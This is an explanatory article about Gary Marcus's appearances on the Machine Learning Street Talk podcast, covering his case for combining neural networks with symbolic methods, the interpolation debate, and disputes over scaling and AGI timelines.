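# Gary Marcus on Machine Learning Street Talk: the limits of deep learning, AI risk and regulation

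## The podcast, its guest and the recorded appearances

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a podcast and video channel about artificial intelligence. Tim Scarfe runs it, and it has released long conversations with researchers and philosophers since 2020. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of the methods behind today's AI, appears in at least four of its releases between June 2021 and June 2025. In them, he mainly argues that neural networks need to work with older, rule-based methods, that making the networks larger will not produce human-level AI, and that governments should regulate the companies building them.

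Machine Learning Street Talk describes its subjects as AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and philosophy of mind, with "the hype surgically removed". Scarfe has a PhD, and in 2023 he was also innovation chief technology officer at XRAI Glass, which makes captioning software for smart glasses. Keith Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, is a regular co-host. According to an older description of the show, Scarfe and Duggar ran it together and Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher, was a regular. The guests come from opposing camps and have included Noam Chomsky, a linguist sceptical of language models, and Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the pioneers of deep learning.

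### Patterns, rules and scale

Deep learning is the technique behind nearly all recent AI. It uses a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers feed the network examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network does well on cases like its examples, although nobody has written down how it should reach its answers.

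A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns by predicting text. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on LLMs.

Symbol manipulation is the older approach, and ordinary software still relies on it. A programmer writes a rule with variables, and the rule applies to whatever values they take, as in algebra. Systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation are called neurosymbolic.

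A car park with a number-plate camera uses both approaches. The camera has to recognise a 7 that is muddy, tilted or half in shadow. Nobody can write a complete rule for what such a 7 looks like, so engineers train a network on thousands of photographs. The computer calculates the fee with a rule. If parking costs £2 an hour, it multiplies the hours by two, which works for a stay of any length, even one that no driver has ever made. Suppose the operator instead trained a network on old receipts, all for stays under eight hours. The network would probably price a stay of five and a half hours correctly. This is interpolation, because the new case lies within the range of the examples. Pricing a stay of forty hours is extrapolation, because it lies outside that range. The network might get it right if it had happened to learn a straight line, but training on those receipts doesn't guarantee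 that it will.

Marcus's criticism of deep learning relies heavily on the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, which some of his opponents reject. In a January 2022 episode of Machine Learning Street Talk, LeCun defended the view that calling neural networks interpolators is specious. On this view, images and text have so many dimensions that almost every new case falls outside the range of the training examples. If so, networks extrapolate all the time, and "extrapolation" needs a tighter definition before anyone can use it to describe their limits.

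Scaling means improving models by increasing their size, their training data and the computing power used to train and run them. The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that further scaling will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Someone can accept that scaling has greatly improved LLMs and still reject the hypothesis.

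### Gary Marcus

Marcus came to AI from the study of the human mind. His research as a professor at New York University combined psychology, linguistics and molecular biology, according to TEDxCERN's *Gary F. Marcus*. He is now an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science there. Introducing him in Mindscape's *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, the physicist Sean Carroll traced his approach to AI to this background, saying that Marcus cares how real people think and wants computers to think better than they do now.

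Marcus argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that the mind manipulates symbols and that the neural networks of the time could not account for this. WGBH's *Gary Marcus* also lists *The Birth of the Mind*, *Kluge* and the bestseller *Guitar Zero* among his books. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019), which presented his criticism of neural networks to a general audience. *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) is about technology companies and how to regulate them.

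Marcus has also worked in the industry he criticises. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016. When he first appeared on MLST, he was chief executive of Robust.AI, which he had also founded.

Marcus's dispute with deep learning researchers is partly about science and partly about manners. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, in November 2021, he described himself as in the field but "pretty critical of it". He attributed the hostility to the years that the people now in power in AI had spent being ignored, and said they were turning "that bitterness into a rejection of other ideas". This is Marcus's account of his opponents' motives, and it has no bearing on whether the other ideas work.

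His best-known attack came four months later, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). The essay opens with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, who told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously be better at reading scans within five years. Marcus answered that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist. That is a fair objection to Hinton's advice about training, but a weaker one to the forecast itself, since software could read certain scans better than doctors without replacing them. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Marcus said that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI, and that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in it to describe what was happening to LLMs.

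Not all of Marcus's critics come from the deep learning side. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who is trying to unify neural networks and symbolic AI in a single formalism, appeared on MLST in August 2024. The episode notes list his criticisms of OpenAI and of Marcus side by side, and the chapter on Marcus runs for seventeen minutes. Domingos and Marcus both want to combine the two approaches, so their disagreement cannot be simply about neural networks versus symbols.

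### The four releases

| Date | Release | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2021 | Episode 54 | Conversation with two guests, Marcus and Luis Lamb | 2 h 24 min |
| 17 August 2024 | Keynote at the AGI-24 conference | Filmed talk with audience questions | 1 h 12 min |
| September 2024 | Interview on *Taming Silicon Valley* | Scarfe interviewing Marcus alone | 1 h 57 min |
| 24 June 2025 | Discussion of AGI and "red lines" | Marcus, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks | 2 h 7 min |

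The 2021 episode came out the year after OpenAI released GPT-3 and the year before ChatGPT, when language models were still debated largely by specialists. Lamb, the other guest, researched neurosymbolic computing and was also secretary of innovation, science and technology in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul. He had recently published a survey of the field, *Neurosymbolic AI: The Third Wave*. Machine Learning Street Talk's *#54 Gary Marcus and Luis Lamb* (2021) lists the subjects as the limits of deep learning, the "semantic foundation" that robust AI would need, and two well-known statements of the opposing view. "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, argued that general methods given ever more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. "Reward Is Enough", a paper Sutton co-wrote, proposed that learning to maximise a reward could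 by itself produce the abilities we call intelligence. Both guests favoured hybrid systems, so neither argued for the opposing view.

The 2024 keynote is a recording of a conference talk, not an MLST interview. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher long associated with the conference series, introduced Marcus, who spoke for about 49 minutes and then took questions. Marcus revisited his keynote from the 2021 conference and said many of the problems he had raised then were still there. According to the summary that comes with Machine Learning Street Talk's *Gary Marcus' keynote at AGI-24* (2024), he complained that LLMs are unreliable, hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently) and do not truly understand concepts. He also called for regulation and predicted a possible "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like those the field had seen before. Of the four releases, this one has the fullest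 written summary of Marcus's own arguments, so it is the firmest basis for attributing positions to him.

The book interview followed in September, the month *Taming Silicon Valley* came out. The journalist Justin Hendrix (2024) gives the publication date as 17 September in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*. The book's central charge, which he quotes, is that AI companies want citizens "to absorb all the negative externalities that might arise from their products", such as political misinformation and fraud with cloned voices, while the companies pay nothing. Hendrix interviewed Marcus for a podcast in the same weeks, so Scarfe's conversation was one of several around the launch. MLST had already put a pre-order link for the book under the keynote.

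In the 2025 discussion, Marcus appeared with Kokotajlo and Hendrycks, who both expect powerful AI much sooner than he does. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and helped create several standard tests of AI models. Going by the chapter times in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), the longest part, about 41 minutes, was on whether present systems have cognitive gaps that scaling will not close. Policy, including limits that AI developers should not cross, took about 25 minutes, forecasting took 16, and alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, took about ten. The sponsors were Google Gemini and Tufa AI Labs, a research company.

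It is unclear who moderated *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), because MLST names three guests and no host. In a machine-written summary, Marcus opens the conversation by questioning the common view that nobody can stop AI development, but he could have done that as the moderator or as a guest who spoke first. The summary is also unreliable. It calls *AI 2027* "AGI 2027", quotes people without naming them, and describes one proposed limit as covering AI agents with expert-level "neurology", where the speaker almost certainly said "virology". MLST's notes link to a transcript, which is a better source for who said what.

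Marcus has not been a regular guest since then. In a list of the hundred Machine Learning Street Talk releases from 1 October 2024 to 2 November 2026, his name appears only in the title of the 2025 discussion. François Chollet, who devised the ARC reasoning tests and shares some of Marcus's doubts about scaling, appears in four titles. Hendrycks came back alone in August 2025, and Kokotajlo returned with a colleague in September 2026. Marcus may have appeared in 2022 or 2023, perhaps as one voice in a compilation.

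Marcus has kept making the argument elsewhere. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, an on-stage interview at a 2026 software event, he said that pure LLMs would not reach AGI and that the big AI companies were quietly adopting symbolic methods. His known statements on MLST all date from June 2025 or earlier, before the run of AI results in mathematics that the show covered in its October 2026 episode "Mathematics Just Changed Forever".

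### Scarfe's side of the conversation

These recordings are much better evidence of Marcus's views than of Scarfe's. The keynote contains almost nothing from Scarfe beyond the decision to release it. The 2025 discussion may contain little more, since Scarfe is not listed as a participant. Episode 54 had two guests, which leaves a host less room to speak, though it ran for nearly two and a half hours. The September 2024 interview is the most likely to show what Scarfe thinks, because he had nearly two hours with one guest and could follow up an answer, object to it or let it pass.

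An interviewer's questions are weak evidence of what he believes, because interviewers often raise objections they do not share. When Brad Carson, a former US congressman who now campaigns on AI policy, came on in May 2026, Machine Learning Street Talk advertised the episode as roughly eighty minutes of Duggar "pushing back". Listeners learn more from this about how Duggar interviews than about where he stands on AI policy.

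Scarfe's opinions are easier to find where he speaks or writes in his own name. In July 2023 Machine Learning Street Talk released a two-hour commentary in which he and David Foster, who writes textbooks on generative AI, reviewed a public debate on whether AI threatens human existence and judged the case for the threat largely speculative. In January 2026 he and the mathematician Jeremy Budd published *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, a long article on creativity in AI. It starts from a distinction between interpolation, extrapolation and invention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had drawn in a 2023 talk. In its notes for a July 2026 episode, Machine Learning Street Talk credits Scarfe with the view that LLMs reach right answers through "fractured, entangled representations", so that they perform well without being competent. This view sounds much like Marcus's, but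 it comes from a separate conversation a year after Marcus was last on the show and doesn't show that the two agreed on air.

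## The case for combining neural networks with symbols

Marcus has defended the same basic argument since the 1990s. People can learn a rule from a few examples and apply it to things they have never encountered, which he takes as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols. Standard neural networks do not reliably apply such rules outside the range of their training examples. He concludes that robust AI needs explicit machinery for manipulating symbols as well as the ability to learn.

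Marcus has argued for symbol manipulation more firmly over time. *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) argued that the popular networks of the day could not extend a universal rule beyond their training examples, and that an architecture with symbol manipulation "might" avoid the problem. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) called symbolic operations over variables "the only known solution", though a partial one, since they do not explain learning.

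Some of the evidence about people comes from infants. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), Marcus (2003) describes an experiment in which seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to strings of syllables such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then heard strings of new syllables and paid attention for longer when the pattern changed, as in "wo fe fe". Because all the syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on familiar ones. Marcus does not claim that people always generalise this freely. When experimenters secretly distorted the feedback from a computer mouse at one or two locations, people corrected their aim there, but corrected it less at locations farther away.

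### Learning to copy from even numbers

Suppose you see four binary numbers, each with its correct output: 1010 gives 1010, 0100 gives 0100, 1110 gives 1110 and 0000 gives 0000. Nearly everyone answers 1111 when then asked for the output for 1111. Marcus trained a simple network on examples like these, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. It copied new even numbers correctly, but it generally produced 1110 for 1111.

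The cause lies in backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. In this network each digit has its own input unit and its own output unit. For the weight that connects input *i* to output *j*, the adjustment after each example is

Δw<sub>ij</sub> = η × δ<sub>j</sub> × x<sub>i</sub>

where η is a small constant, δ<sub>j</sub> measures the error at the output and x<sub>i</sub> is the value of the input. The last digit of every training example is 0, so for that input x<sub>i</sub> is always 0 and the adjustment is always 0. However long training lasts, the weights leaving that input never change. The error at each output also depends only on that output's own target, so nothing the network learns about copying the first three digits carries over to the fourth. Marcus calls this "training independence". Extra layers do not cure it, because the network must still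 learn the final step to each output separately.

A second experiment shows that an unused input does not fully explain the failure. Marcus trained a network to invert binary numbers (1110 becomes 0001) on all sixteen possible inputs. He also trained it to copy numbers when a control unit was on, but only with numbers ending in 0. The network still failed to copy 1111, even though the last input had been active many times during the inversion training.

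Marcus grants that the network's answer is mathematically sound, since the last digit is never 1 in the training data. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) note that many readers ridiculed the task, and that there is no unique correct answer when test cases vary in a way the training data did not. They still defend the example, because real training data usually leaves out some kinds of variation that a useful system will encounter.

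### What removes the failure

The simplest fix is to include some odd numbers in the training data, so that the network can learn to copy the last digit like any other. But this does not make the network better at extrapolation, because the test cases now fall inside the training range.

Changing the network or the way it encodes numbers can also work. After a plain one-layer network failed, Mitchell and colleagues tried four changes. All four produced nearly perfect copies of the odd numbers, but they differ in how far they would extend.

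| Change | Why it helps | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|
| Encode the digit 0 as 1, and 1 as 0 | The last input is now always on, so its weight can change | Fails if more than one digit is constant in training |
| Require an orthogonal weight matrix, which preserves lengths and angles | Everything in the input must reach the output | The same limit |
| Use a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position | Copying learned at one position applies at all of them | Works for numbers of any length |
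| Convert the digits into a single value | One weight handles every number | Works for any size of number, and for other linear functions |

The last of these is close to a solution Marcus had described. A network that represents a variable with one unit, joined to the output by a single connection of weight 1.0, copies every number, including numbers that were not in its training data. He warned in the book that simple claims such as "Multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules" are incorrect. He was criticizing networks that spread a variable over several units and learn by backpropagation.

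Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, measured the effect of convolution more directly. They trained two one-layer networks, one ordinary and one convolutional, on the sixteen even numbers from 0 to 30 and tested them on the odd ones. Over a hundred runs, the ordinary network averaged 12% correct and the convolutional one 100%. They also used shared weights to solve a version of the infant task with unseen syllables. Convolution was already a standard part of image recognition, so the fix did not require a separate symbolic program.

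Both sides can cite this result. It shows that a neural network can apply a rule to an input it never saw in training, but the researchers knew which rule they wanted and chose an architecture that suited it. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that in all the known repairs, a person supplies the right structure in advance. Marcus similarly counts convolution as innate knowledge that has proved "massively valuable".

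The even-number example proves that a network can fit its training examples perfectly without learning the rule behind them. Marcus's whole argument needs more than that, and the example doesn't prove that every network will fail in this way or that explicit symbols are the only remedy. It also provides little direct evidence about LLMs, because the transformer, the architecture behind them, applies the same weights at every position in a text, and this kind of sharing let the copying network succeed.

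Rocha and colleagues treat the copying failure as one half of a more general problem. The other half is that many networks cannot follow a curve beyond the training range, because they build their output from straight pieces and continue the last piece from there. When the researchers trained small networks on the function x², going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the networks learned where to put the bends. More data inside the range does not make the line curve beyond it. In the car park from the previous section, such a network might well price a forty-hour stay correctly at a flat £2 an hour, because the true rule is a straight line, but it could not predict a daily cap that starts at ten hours.

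Some of Marcus's defenders go further and say that a larger model could not settle the matter however well it performed. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) argues that a trained network holds "a record of outcomes" rather than an operation, as an algebra does, so a large model that forms the past tense of more invented verbs "answers a question Marcus was not asking". But if correct answers to new cases do not count as evidence of a rule, then the dispute is about mechanisms inside the network, and wrong answers alone cannot settle it in Marcus's favour either.

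### The 2020 programme

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus aims for what he calls robust AI, a system that applies its knowledge reliably across many situations, as an ordinary adult does. This is a less ambitious goal than superhuman intelligence. His programme has four parts, all of which he considers necessary.

The first is a **hybrid architecture**, which combines learning from large amounts of data with operations over variables. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker had proposed a small hybrid decades earlier to explain how children learn the English past tense. In their model, a rule adds "-ed" to regular verbs, and a memory resembling a neural network stores irregular forms such as "sang".

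The second is **prior knowledge**. Anyone who knows that liquid escapes from a broken bottle can apply this to bottles of any size or colour. Marcus thinks machines should learn most such facts but start with basic frameworks for space, time and causality, which would make the rest easier to learn. He, Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue wrote general axioms about objects and containers from which a program might work out how an unfamiliar tea kettle pours.

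**Reasoning** is the third part. Marcus's best example is CYC, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense down in formal logic. CYC could draw sensible conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* knew and intended at each point, but people first had to translate the plot into logic by hand. The project had taken thousands of person-years, and Marcus concedes that the payoff "has not been compelling".

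The fourth part, **world models**, would do that translation automatically. A system would read a story or watch a scene, record who and what is in it, and update the record as things change. Marcus's example of a system without such a record was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When a prompt described six frogs on a log, then said two left and three joined, GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. When asked where someone's clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner, it answered "at my mom's house". Both answers were of the right kind, a number and a place, but GPT-2 had not kept track of the facts.

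An early model, GPT-2, made those errors, and current LLMs handle six frogs easily. Even in 2020, the examples supported Marcus's diagnosis better than his proposed solution. They showed that GPT-2 had no dependable model of the situation, but not whether a network could acquire one through training or engineers would have to build it in. No system then combined all four parts of the programme.

### Lamb's contribution: ways of joining the two

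Marcus mostly argues why AI needs hybrids, while Luis Lamb's field studies how to build them. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Garcez and Lamb (2020) want researchers to stop arguing about symbols versus neurons and ask how a system can compute and learn with symbols, inside or outside a network. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) later explained that the "third wave" in their subtitle follows the hand-written knowledge of the 1980s and the deep learning of the 2010s.

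Garcez and Lamb see the two methods as complementary. A statement about all cases is easy to reason with but hard for a network to learn, since in principle the network would have to see every case. A network can learn that some case exists from a single example, but that kind of statement is more awkward to reason with.

Neural networks and symbols are difficult to combine because backpropagation requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error. A logical rule that returns only true or false does not provide this information. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, Yann LeCun cites backpropagation's requirement as a reason not to add a special mechanism for symbols to networks ("Absolutely not!"). He does want networks to reason, though, and doesn't mind if others call the result neurosymbolic.

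Logic Tensor Networks, one of the systems Garcez and Lamb describe, avoid the problem by giving statements degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose the rule is that every father is an ancestor, and the network gives 0.9 to "Tom is Ann's father" but only 0.3 to "Tom is Ann's ancestor". In one common version of many-valued logic, the truth of "if A, then B" is the smaller of 1 and 1 − A + B. The rule's truth is therefore 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4, which is 0.6 short of fully true. The system adds this shortfall to the error that training tries to reduce, and backpropagation adjusts the weights so that the two answers fit the rule better.

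The weakness of this method is that it applies the rule only during training. Afterward, the network answers from its weights and may break the rule for a family it has not seen. Logic Tensor Networks therefore fail the test that Rocha and colleagues propose, which is whether a system carries out the exact rule when it produces an answer. A system passes if it extracts a program from what it has learned and then runs that program.

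Garcez and Lamb suggest something similar as a practical recipe. A network learns from data, engineers extract a symbolic description from it, a conventional program reasons with the description, and the conclusions guide further training. Extraction is the hard part, and they report that when researchers extracted rules from several stacked networks, inaccuracies could build up from one layer to the next. But Asim Munawar of IBM told Communications of the ACM that distinct neural and symbolic systems passing messages are "not the right approach", and that his group builds networks in which the two are the same thing.

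### "The Bitter Lesson" and "Reward Is Enough"

In "The Bitter Lesson", one of the two opposing texts discussed in episode 54, Rich Sutton warns against the kind of work Marcus recommends. Looking back on seventy years of AI research, he argues that researchers who built their own understanding of a problem into their systems did better for a while, but then lost to simpler methods running on more powerful computers.

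Marcus had answered the essay a year before the episode. He wrote that Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. Winning at Go is unlike improvising an air filter for the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft, a one-off problem that nobody could have practised millions of times. This reply was reasonable in 2020 but is weaker now, because LLMs have since become useful for a lot of open-ended work, and much of the improvement came from more data and computing power.

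Marcus can better defend his position by distinguishing knowledge from machinery. Sutton's lesson fits CYC very well, since people spent decades typing in facts, but it fits variables and binding less well, because they contain no facts about any subject. Both men can use AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an example. Marcus counts it as a hybrid because it combines neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. But search is also one of the two general methods that Sutton's essay recommends, along with learning.

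The disagreement is sharper over built-in knowledge. In a 2019 debate, Yoshua Bengio accepted convolution because it takes about three lines of code, but worried about building in much more. Marcus replied that the number of lines hardly matters, and that researchers should ask which starting knowledge makes the rest easiest to learn. That question has to be answered by experiment. The bitter lesson is a generalisation from past experiments, so it is a reason to expect Marcus's approach to lose, but not proof that it will.

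Marcus's paper predates "Reward Is Enough" (2021), but it does criticise learning from reward alone. DeepMind's DQN system learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level by trying to increase its score, with no explicit model of the ball or the paddle. When other researchers moved the paddle in Breakout up by a few pixels, the performance of similar systems dropped sharply. The example shows how narrow such learning can be when the environment never varies. It is a weaker point against "Reward Is Enough", which is about rich environments that would require many abilities at once.

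Marcus could also accept much of "Reward Is Enough" without giving up his own view. The paper is about what an agent should learn to maximise, and leaves open what the agent must contain to succeed. An agent trained only on reward might develop variables and rules along the way. Marcus allows for this in his 2020 paper, writing that if a successful network's parts turned out to match those of symbol manipulation, it would be a victory for both sides.

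### Whether tool use vindicates Marcus

Many LLMs can now write a short program, send it to an interpreter and use the result in their answer. Marcus counts this as neurosymbolic. According to Antithesis, he said in 2026 that AI companies were quietly adopting symbolic methods, and gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as his example.

He was already using the same definition before the new products came out. In 2020 he counted Google Search as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a large database of facts. He also counted OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. A neural network controlled the fingers, but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves. The word "neural" appears thirteen times in OpenAI's paper, while "symbolic" does not appear at all.

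Critics answer that a general model using a tool is not the architecture Marcus proposed. The symbols stay outside the network, and developers have not built frameworks for space, time and causality into the model. It learned to write programs from huge amounts of text and further training, much as Sutton would have recommended. Neural networks themselves also run on ordinary software, as Marcus points out, so if using symbolic software somewhere were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the label would cover all of them.

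The field's classification supports Marcus on the label. Garcez and Lamb discuss six types of system proposed by the computer scientist Henry Kautz. In one, a neural network handles one task and exchanges inputs and outputs with a symbolic system that handles another. An LLM with a code interpreter fits that description. It falls well short of Kautz's most ambitious type, in which symbolic reasoning takes place inside the network.

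Tool use also supports Marcus's practical claim that AI needs symbol manipulation "in our toolkit". Suppose a driver asks an LLM for the price of forty hours' parking. The model writes a line of code that multiplies the hours by two, and the interpreter returns £80, even if the training data contains no similar receipt. But the model still has to choose the right rule. If it overlooks a daily cap on the tariff board, the interpreter will do the multiplication correctly and return the wrong fee. Rocha and colleagues make the general point that an answer inherits the limits of every learned component that helped to produce it.

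The subject came up again in the 2025 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks, *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*. It has a chapter of about eight minutes on whether tools and neurosymbolic AI can fill the gaps in current systems, soon after a chapter on those systems' unreliable chess. An LLM that passes each position to a chess engine will play superbly, but the improvement doesn't show whether the LLM itself can keep track of the board. That may not matter to someone who wants a reliable product, but it is the main issue for Marcus's claim about what networks lack.

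Mathematics is a harder case. In 2026 AI models wrote proofs for several problems that had been open for decades, and some of the proofs came with versions checked by Lean, a program that requires every step to follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. This checking is pure symbol manipulation, and it makes a proof trustworthy even if the model that wrote it often makes mistakes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant.

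Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, however, and the model did the finding. If it used Lean during the search, trying steps and learning from the rejections, the system resembles AlphaGo, and Marcus can reasonably count it as a hybrid. If Lean, the symbolic program, was used only to check the finished proof, the network found the proof without its help. That would be evidence against the view that networks cannot reason reliably enough with abstract rules to do original mathematics. The network might still have developed its own variables and rules, which Marcus has long said researchers could discover only by looking inside it. Lean cannot show whether this happened, because it checks the finished proof and not the process that produced it.

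## Whether larger models overcome the limits

The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that neural networks can do more than Marcus expected, but they are stronger evidence against some of his claims about LLMs than against others. He makes three claims that are easy to confuse. He says that scaling brings diminishing returns, so each further increase in data and computing power improves the models less. He also says that LLMs are unreliable and that they don't understand what they are writing about.

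Any of these could be true without the others. A calculator is reliable without understanding anything, and a student can understand algebra but still get a third of the answers wrong. Similarly, Budd and Scarfe point out that a weak chess player who works through a position and picks a bad move has still reasoned, while Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, might see the best move at once without reasoning.

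The claims also need different evidence. Scores on standard tests over time help show whether returns are diminishing, and error rates in ordinary work help measure reliability. Understanding is the hardest to test because it concerns how a system reaches its answers, and a bad method can produce a right answer.

### Diminishing returns

Nobody disputes that the returns from more computing power diminish in one sense. Suppose that ten times the computing power cuts a model's error by a fifth. Three such steps take the error from 10% to 8%, then 6.4%, then 5.1%, while the computing power rises a thousandfold.

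According to Machine Learning Street Talk, Marcus argued in his 2024 keynote that the field was already getting diminishing returns from its current methods. Soon after that year's Nobel Prizes, he told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that more data had not solved the core technical problems and that the biggest training runs were disappointing the companies behind them.

He had a point about the method. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model of the older kind, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of Chollet's puzzles, while OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to a good result, to train o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. The improvement came from this new kind of training and from using more computing power to answer, not simply from a bigger model trained on more text.

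LLMs kept improving quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Marcus's claim has held up fairly well if he meant only that feeding models more text would not be enough, but it was wrong as a forecast that LLMs would soon stop improving quickly.

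### The case from errors

Marcus's 2024 case was mostly about reliability and understanding. He told Hoffmann that an LLM approximates the function of how people use language, which "is not the same thing as learning a function". He compared this to the difference between knowing what "even number" means and having a long list of even numbers. A system that has only the list cannot reliably obey a general instruction such as "don't hallucinate", because it doesn't grasp the principle.

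Marcus's example was the river-crossing puzzle, in which someone must ferry passengers across under certain restrictions. Models gave solutions that resembled the right answer but included absurd steps or things the question had never mentioned. Marcus concluded that they have no real representation of a man, a woman or a boat. The errors don't establish this, only that a model fell back on a familiar pattern in those cases, as people sometimes do with trick questions.

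A better test changes the wording of a problem but keeps its logic. Budd and Scarfe report that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati disguised a set of planning tasks this way and found that GPT-4's performance fell sharply. A system that had solved the original tasks by working through their logic should have been able to solve the disguised ones too. Budd and Scarfe also describe an October 2025 study that asked four reasoning models to solve simple visual puzzles and explain the rule behind each. The models scored as high as 77.7%, against 73% for people, but more of the models' correct answers than people's relied on a rule that missed the intended idea. The models' accuracy therefore overstated their understanding, though Budd and Scarfe allow that newer models might do better.

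Marcus also used chess as an example, telling Hoffmann that generative AI does not work for the formal reasoning the game requires. Playing strength alone could not settle this, because a weak but legal move may only show poor judgement. An illegal move suggests that the model has lost track of the board, so the most useful test would count illegal moves in unfamiliar positions, without help from a chess engine.

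### The 2025 dispute

In June 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028, meaning he thought it as likely to arrive by then as later. According to *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, he based the forecast on trends in computing power, while Marcus argued that the basic cognitive problems he had described in 2001 were still unsolved.

One speaker, unnamed in the machine-written summary of the discussion, described a forecasting method called "benchmarks plus gaps". The forecaster extends the trend in test scores until models reach the top, then adds time for whatever the tests leave out. Marcus's objection applies to the second step. In another unattributed quotation, which matches the position the show notes give him, the speaker grants "some quantitative improvement but no principled solution to any of the gaps". A principled solution would presumably rule out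 a type of error, as convolution did for the copying network, instead of making it rarer. A forecaster has little basis for estimating how long a gap will take to close if nobody knows what would close it.

The first step has problems too. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, relied heavily on the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that one setting in the group's forecasting model, which controls whether progress on this measure speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed this among the "huge weaknesses" of the method. They added that nobody knows what time horizon would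 be long enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers.

The participants also argued about data contamination. If a test question or a close variant was in the training data, a model can score well by remembering the answer. In *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, a speaker complained that performance on new problems "is not good" once contamination is ruled out. The speaker added that this matters especially for "programming AGI", since nobody has written that program before.

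The "superhuman coder", which had its own chapter, is an AI that can do the work of the best programmers at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. In Kokotajlo's scenario, such a system speeds up AI research, which then produces the abilities that are still missing. He therefore doesn't need to show how each of Marcus's gaps will close, only that they won't stop AI from becoming very good at programming and research. Marcus's case is strongest if the same gaps also limit AI in those two areas.

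### The record to December 2026

Kokotajlo's expectations have moved in both directions since *AI 2027*. His group uses two milestones besides AGI. The first is an "automated coder", which is AI good enough at writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is AI good enough at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team in the world without AI.

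| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely, median somewhat later |
| June 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

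The first row comes from a clarification that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added to *AI 2027* (2025) after readers took 2027 for a firm prediction. The April 2026 change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

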